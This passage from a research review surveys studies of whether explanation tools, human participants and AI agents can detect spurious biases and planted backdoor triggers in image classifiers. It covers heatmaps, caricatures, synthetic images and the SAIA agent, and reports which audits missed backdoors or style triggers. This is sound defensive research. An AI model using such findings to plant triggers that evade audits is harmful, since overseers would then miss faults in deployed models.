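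The same judgement applies to texture, because an elephant's skin is a real property of elephants. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A field of crops has no characteristic outline, so a network that ignored texture would lose much of the information it needs to recognise one.

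## Would someone who does not suspect the bias notice it?

The glasses in FaceNet's reconstructions surprised Rombach and colleagues, so people can evidently notice a bias they were not looking for. But we can learn little from one success about how often people miss such biases, because people don't report the biases they overlook. To measure this, researchers plant a bias in a network and check whether people who don't know about it find it.

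### Planted biases in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, and nobody has told the engineer. The researchers ask whether the usual tools for explaining networks would reveal the problem.

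The researchers used X-rays of knees, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which a network sorts into five age groups. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to signal-free images that the network had assigned to other classes. The "spurious score" is the share of these images that switched to the class linked to the signal, so it is 0.9 if 90 out of 100 switch. They called a network biased if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The study therefore covers only strong biases, which should be the easiest to detect.

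They tested three kinds of tool:

- **Feature attribution** produces a heatmap of the pixels that matter most to the output.
- **Concept activation**, the method that linked arms to dumbbells, tests a concept that the user has to choose and illustrate with example images.
- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that most influenced the network's result for a given image.

The researchers asked three questions about each tool. First, when someone tests an image that contains the signal, does the tool point to the signal? Second, do its explanations of an ordinary image look the same for a biased and a normal network, so that the user gets no warning? Third, do its explanations of an image with the signal look the same for both networks, so that the tool would raise a false alarm about the normal one?

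The table shows the results for heatmaps of hand X-rays as similarity scores between 0 and 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Guided backpropagation is one of the four heatmap methods they tested.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag, guided backpropagation | Tag, other three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation | Blur, other three methods |
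|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased network and ideal answer, image with signal | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.13 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Biased and normal network, ordinary image | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.64 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Biased and normal network, image with signal | 0.68 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.49 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well in images that had one, but they did not mark the blur. They also tended to mark the tag for normal networks, which did not use it.

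Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of ordinary images give no warning of an unknown tag. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps were very similar for both networks. The other three methods' heatmaps differed between the networks, but those of two normal networks might differ just as much, and an engineer with only one network has nothing to compare it with.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when someone tested for them. Testing only the parts of the hand a radiologist would examine gave no sign of any of the three. An automatic version, which cuts images into segments to use as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of the images. Training-point ranking could even be reassuring, because with a biased network, more of the top-ranked training images came from the same class as the test image, which usually counts as a good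 sign.

### Two hundred people judge a network

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | No warning, normal network | No warning, biased network | Warning, normal network | Warning, biased network |
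|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No tool led participants to clearly reject the biased network without a warning. Only concept activation did so after a warning, and only for visible signals.

The ratings are slightly more encouraging. Even without a warning, heatmaps and concept activation lowered the biased network's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a typical participant had some doubts and still would not have stopped the network from being used.

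None of these tools rebuilds an image from a representation, so applying the results to reconstruction is an inference. One advantage of reconstruction over concept activation is that the investigator does not have to name the tag first, but they do have to invert an image that contains one. If 30% of the X-rays have a tag, ten random X-rays have a 97% chance of including at least one. If one X-ray in 1,000 has a tag, the chance is 1%. A blurred background would be even harder to notice, because many reconstructions from deep layers are blurry anyway.

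### Caricatures of 24 unusual networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a method much closer to reconstruction. They used caricatures, a variant of DeepDream. For a photograph x, the program searches for the image x′ that maximises

⟨Φ(x′), Φ(x)⟩

One study trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting values and compared them with 24 unusual ones. Four of the unusual networks had learned from photographs with the class number printed in the bottom right corner. The share of photographs with a number ranged from 10% to 100% across the four networks. Six others had a backdoor, a planted pattern of pixels that causes wrong answers.

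A program made caricatures of 50 ordinary photographs from seven layers of each network. It then calculated an anomaly score:

A = (average distance to the normal networks' caricatures) / (average distance between the normal networks' caricatures)

If the normal networks' caricatures are 0.4 apart on average and a new network's are 0.5 away from them, A is 1.25. The program flagged a network if its average score was higher than that of every one of the 12 normal networks. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues' comparison, this allows for the ordinary differences between normal networks.

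The caricatures flagged all six networks with backdoors but only one of the four trained with printed numbers. They also missed three networks trained without one of the classes and one trained on photographs with blurred faces. Integrated gradients, a heatmap method, flagged all four networks trained with printed numbers but only one with a backdoor. Someone who doesn't already know what the fault is cannot tell which of the two methods to use.

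Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether images containing the printed number had higher anomaly scores. The table shows how often a random image with the number, or with the backdoor's pattern, scored higher than a random image without it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Layer | Printed number | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest layer tested | 48–57% | 37–52% |
| Deepest layer tested | 51–64% | 69–93% |

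The difference between layers supports looking deep in the network, at least for backdoors. For the printed numbers, 25 of the 28 results across all layers were between 40% and 60%, which the researchers consider indistinguishable from chance.

A person might still do better than the program, because they could immediately recognise a small number in the corner that barely changes the distance between two whole pictures. But when the researchers compared caricatures from a normal network and one trained with printed numbers, they thought the two looked very similar. They also designed the tests to be easy, and few investigators have 12 normal networks to compare with.

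### Choosing a planted trigger from eight options

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet50 to give a wrong answer whenever one of 12 triggers appeared, then asked people to find these planted associations by looking at synthetic images.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
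| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each patch or style, the researchers altered one training image in 3,000. For each natural object, they chose photographs that already contained the object, about one training image in 1,500, and changed only the labels. The natural-object cases are therefore the most like an ordinary dataset bias.

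Nine methods produced images for each affected class. For every method, 100 people looked at its ten best images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no method reached 50%. The best reached 49%, according to Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. If everyone who failed to recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it:

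(0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.42

The results for activation maximisation depended heavily on how the program built the image. Images whose pixels were generated by a small network were among the most helpful, but there was little evidence that images built by combining wave patterns helped. Images made for units inside the network helped less than images made for the class itself. The other successful methods searched for patches that would fool the network when pasted into a photograph. People scored highest when they saw the images from all nine methods, though not by a significant margin.

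No method helped people identify the style triggers. Adebayo and colleagues' tools had similar trouble with blur. Like style and blur, the grain of a hospital's scanner covers the whole image, so it may be just as hard to recognise.

This task was easier than noticing a bias unprompted, because the right answer was always among the options. Casper and colleagues add that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, which may also make them easier to find than real faults. The planted associations were also absurd. Forks in an image made for "cicada" are much easier to recognize as wrong than sand in an image made for "leatherback turtle", which looks natural.

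### Finding a trigger without a list

The network also had four secret triggers, all natural objects. Five teams entered the 2024 competition, where researchers could use any method to identify the triggers but were given no list of options.

| Class the trigger leads to | Trigger | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | None |
| Drum | Carrot | Barrel, basket |
| Coho salmon | Chair | White dog |
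| Punching bag | Potted plant | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, and two teams found all four triggers. Synthetic images can therefore reveal an association that nobody has named, although the teams knew that each class had a trigger.

Some of the wrong guesses are informative. The guess of boxing gloves may well have been a real association the network had learned from ImageNet, since gloves often appear near punching bags. Another team found that maximising a class score tended to bring out the ordinary features of the class and obscure the trigger. An investigator looking for an unknown bias has the same difficulty, because most of what appears in the image will be harmless.

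Both teams that found every trigger compared the altered network with an unaltered one. One team measured which concepts affected the altered network more than the unaltered one. A developer whose only training data are biased has no unbiased network to compare against.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

A bias is easier to notice if the pictures give people an accurate idea of what the network responds to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well pictures do this for feature maps from Inception V1. Participants studied images that strongly activated a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

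Participants were right 82% of the time after studying synthetic images and 92% after studying natural photographs. They also answered faster and more confidently with the photographs. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who did not.

These percentages are probably too high, because participants could also study images that barely activated the feature map. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that people still beat chance on this kind of task when researchers replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones, because they could rule out one of the answers. But in a version without this problem, where participants studied only one strongly activating image, they were also right more often with a natural photograph (73%) than with a synthetic image (65%).

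Supporters of synthetic images argue that photographs mix what activates a unit with things that merely accompany it. If a unit responds to grass, the photographs that activate it most may all show cows on grass, whereas a synthetic image could show the grass alone. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim by showing people two versions of a photograph, each with a plain square over a different place, and asking which would activate the unit more.

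| Images studied beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Natural photographs | about 66% |
| Synthetic images | about 67% |

Always choosing the version that left the main object more visible would have scored 63%. Both kinds of image helped a little, and the synthetic ones had no significant advantage. The task limits how well anyone could do, since a square of fixed size may cover several features. MACO, a newer technique for making synthetic images, may be better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that it helped people more than the older technique did on a similar task.

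These results support Geirhos and colleagues' advice to show real photographs alongside synthetic images.

### Describing a pattern in one's own words

People may also overlook a bias because a network has too many features to inspect. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Each ImageNet class then depended on 20 to 30 features instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

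People saw pictures of five features that the network used for a class, without being told the class, and chose which of three photographs the network would most strongly assign to it. They were right 63% of the time for the retrained layer and 36% for the original, compared with 33% for random guessing. The features were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from having fewer of them to consider.

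In another experiment, crowd workers looked at photographs from two classes that activated the same feature. They had to say whether the photographs shared a pattern, describe it in their own words, and judge whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Like the crowd workers who labelled features for *Salient ImageNet*, they had no list of suspected biases. Their descriptions included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Adding these patterns to other photographs changed the retrained classifier's answer to the expected class.

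The same approach exposed a problem in a language model that detects toxic comments. An earlier version had treated words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had trained a new version to correct this. Wong and colleagues found that the new version treated such words as evidence that a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment changed the verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the retrained last layer and 62.2% of the time with the original one, so retraining that layer had not created the problem.

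The researchers already knew that identity words had caused trouble in the earlier version. Even so, this is better evidence that people can find a real fault by inspecting a network's features than a planted trigger would be, particularly because a simple test confirmed the fault.

### AI models as inspectors

An AI model can inspect far more images than a person can, but in an early test by Casper and colleagues, CLIP did worse than the human participants on the same multiple-choice questions about triggers. More recent systems also run their own experiments.

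Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024 that can process images. SAIA looks for properties that an image network relies on:

1. It suggests a property, such as an educational setting for "teddy bear", then generates or edits images and records the network's scores.
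2. Once it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model writes descriptions of new images with and without the property, and an image generator draws them.
3. If the network's scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In the teddy bear example, it found that the highest scores went to images of children interacting with the bear.

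The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial networks with known dependencies. Each network combined an object detector with a program that lowered the detector's score when a chosen property was absent. Another language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those from three simpler methods. For strong dependencies, it judged SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth about 60% of the time.

SAIA's descriptions were less accurate when the dependency was unexpected. For example, one network detected aprons better when men wore them, the reverse of the usual association. Li and colleagues think the language model's assumptions may limit which explanations it considers. An AI inspector can therefore have the same weakness as a person who does not suspect the bias.

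It also tended to stop too early. In networks that required two properties at once, it found both in 80% of cases. When either property was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

SAIA also found dependencies in real networks that the researchers say nobody had reported before. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector trained for self-driving cars, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Because all 130 artificial networks had a planted dependency, the benchmark cannot measure how often SAIA would falsely report a dependency in a network without one. The risk is real, because DEXTER's written reports had raised concerns about biases nobody had planted.

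*SPELUNKA* (2026) uses image captions and language models to look for unexpected associations in models that combine images and text. It needs no labelled groups or manual inspection, and often identified such associations better than the methods its developers compared it with.

Anthropic came closest to testing an AI inspector that works from reconstructed representations, which SAIA and SPELUNKA do not use. It gave an automated investigator written descriptions of a language model's representations. The investigator did better with these than with other tools, but it still missed the hidden cause more than five times out of six.
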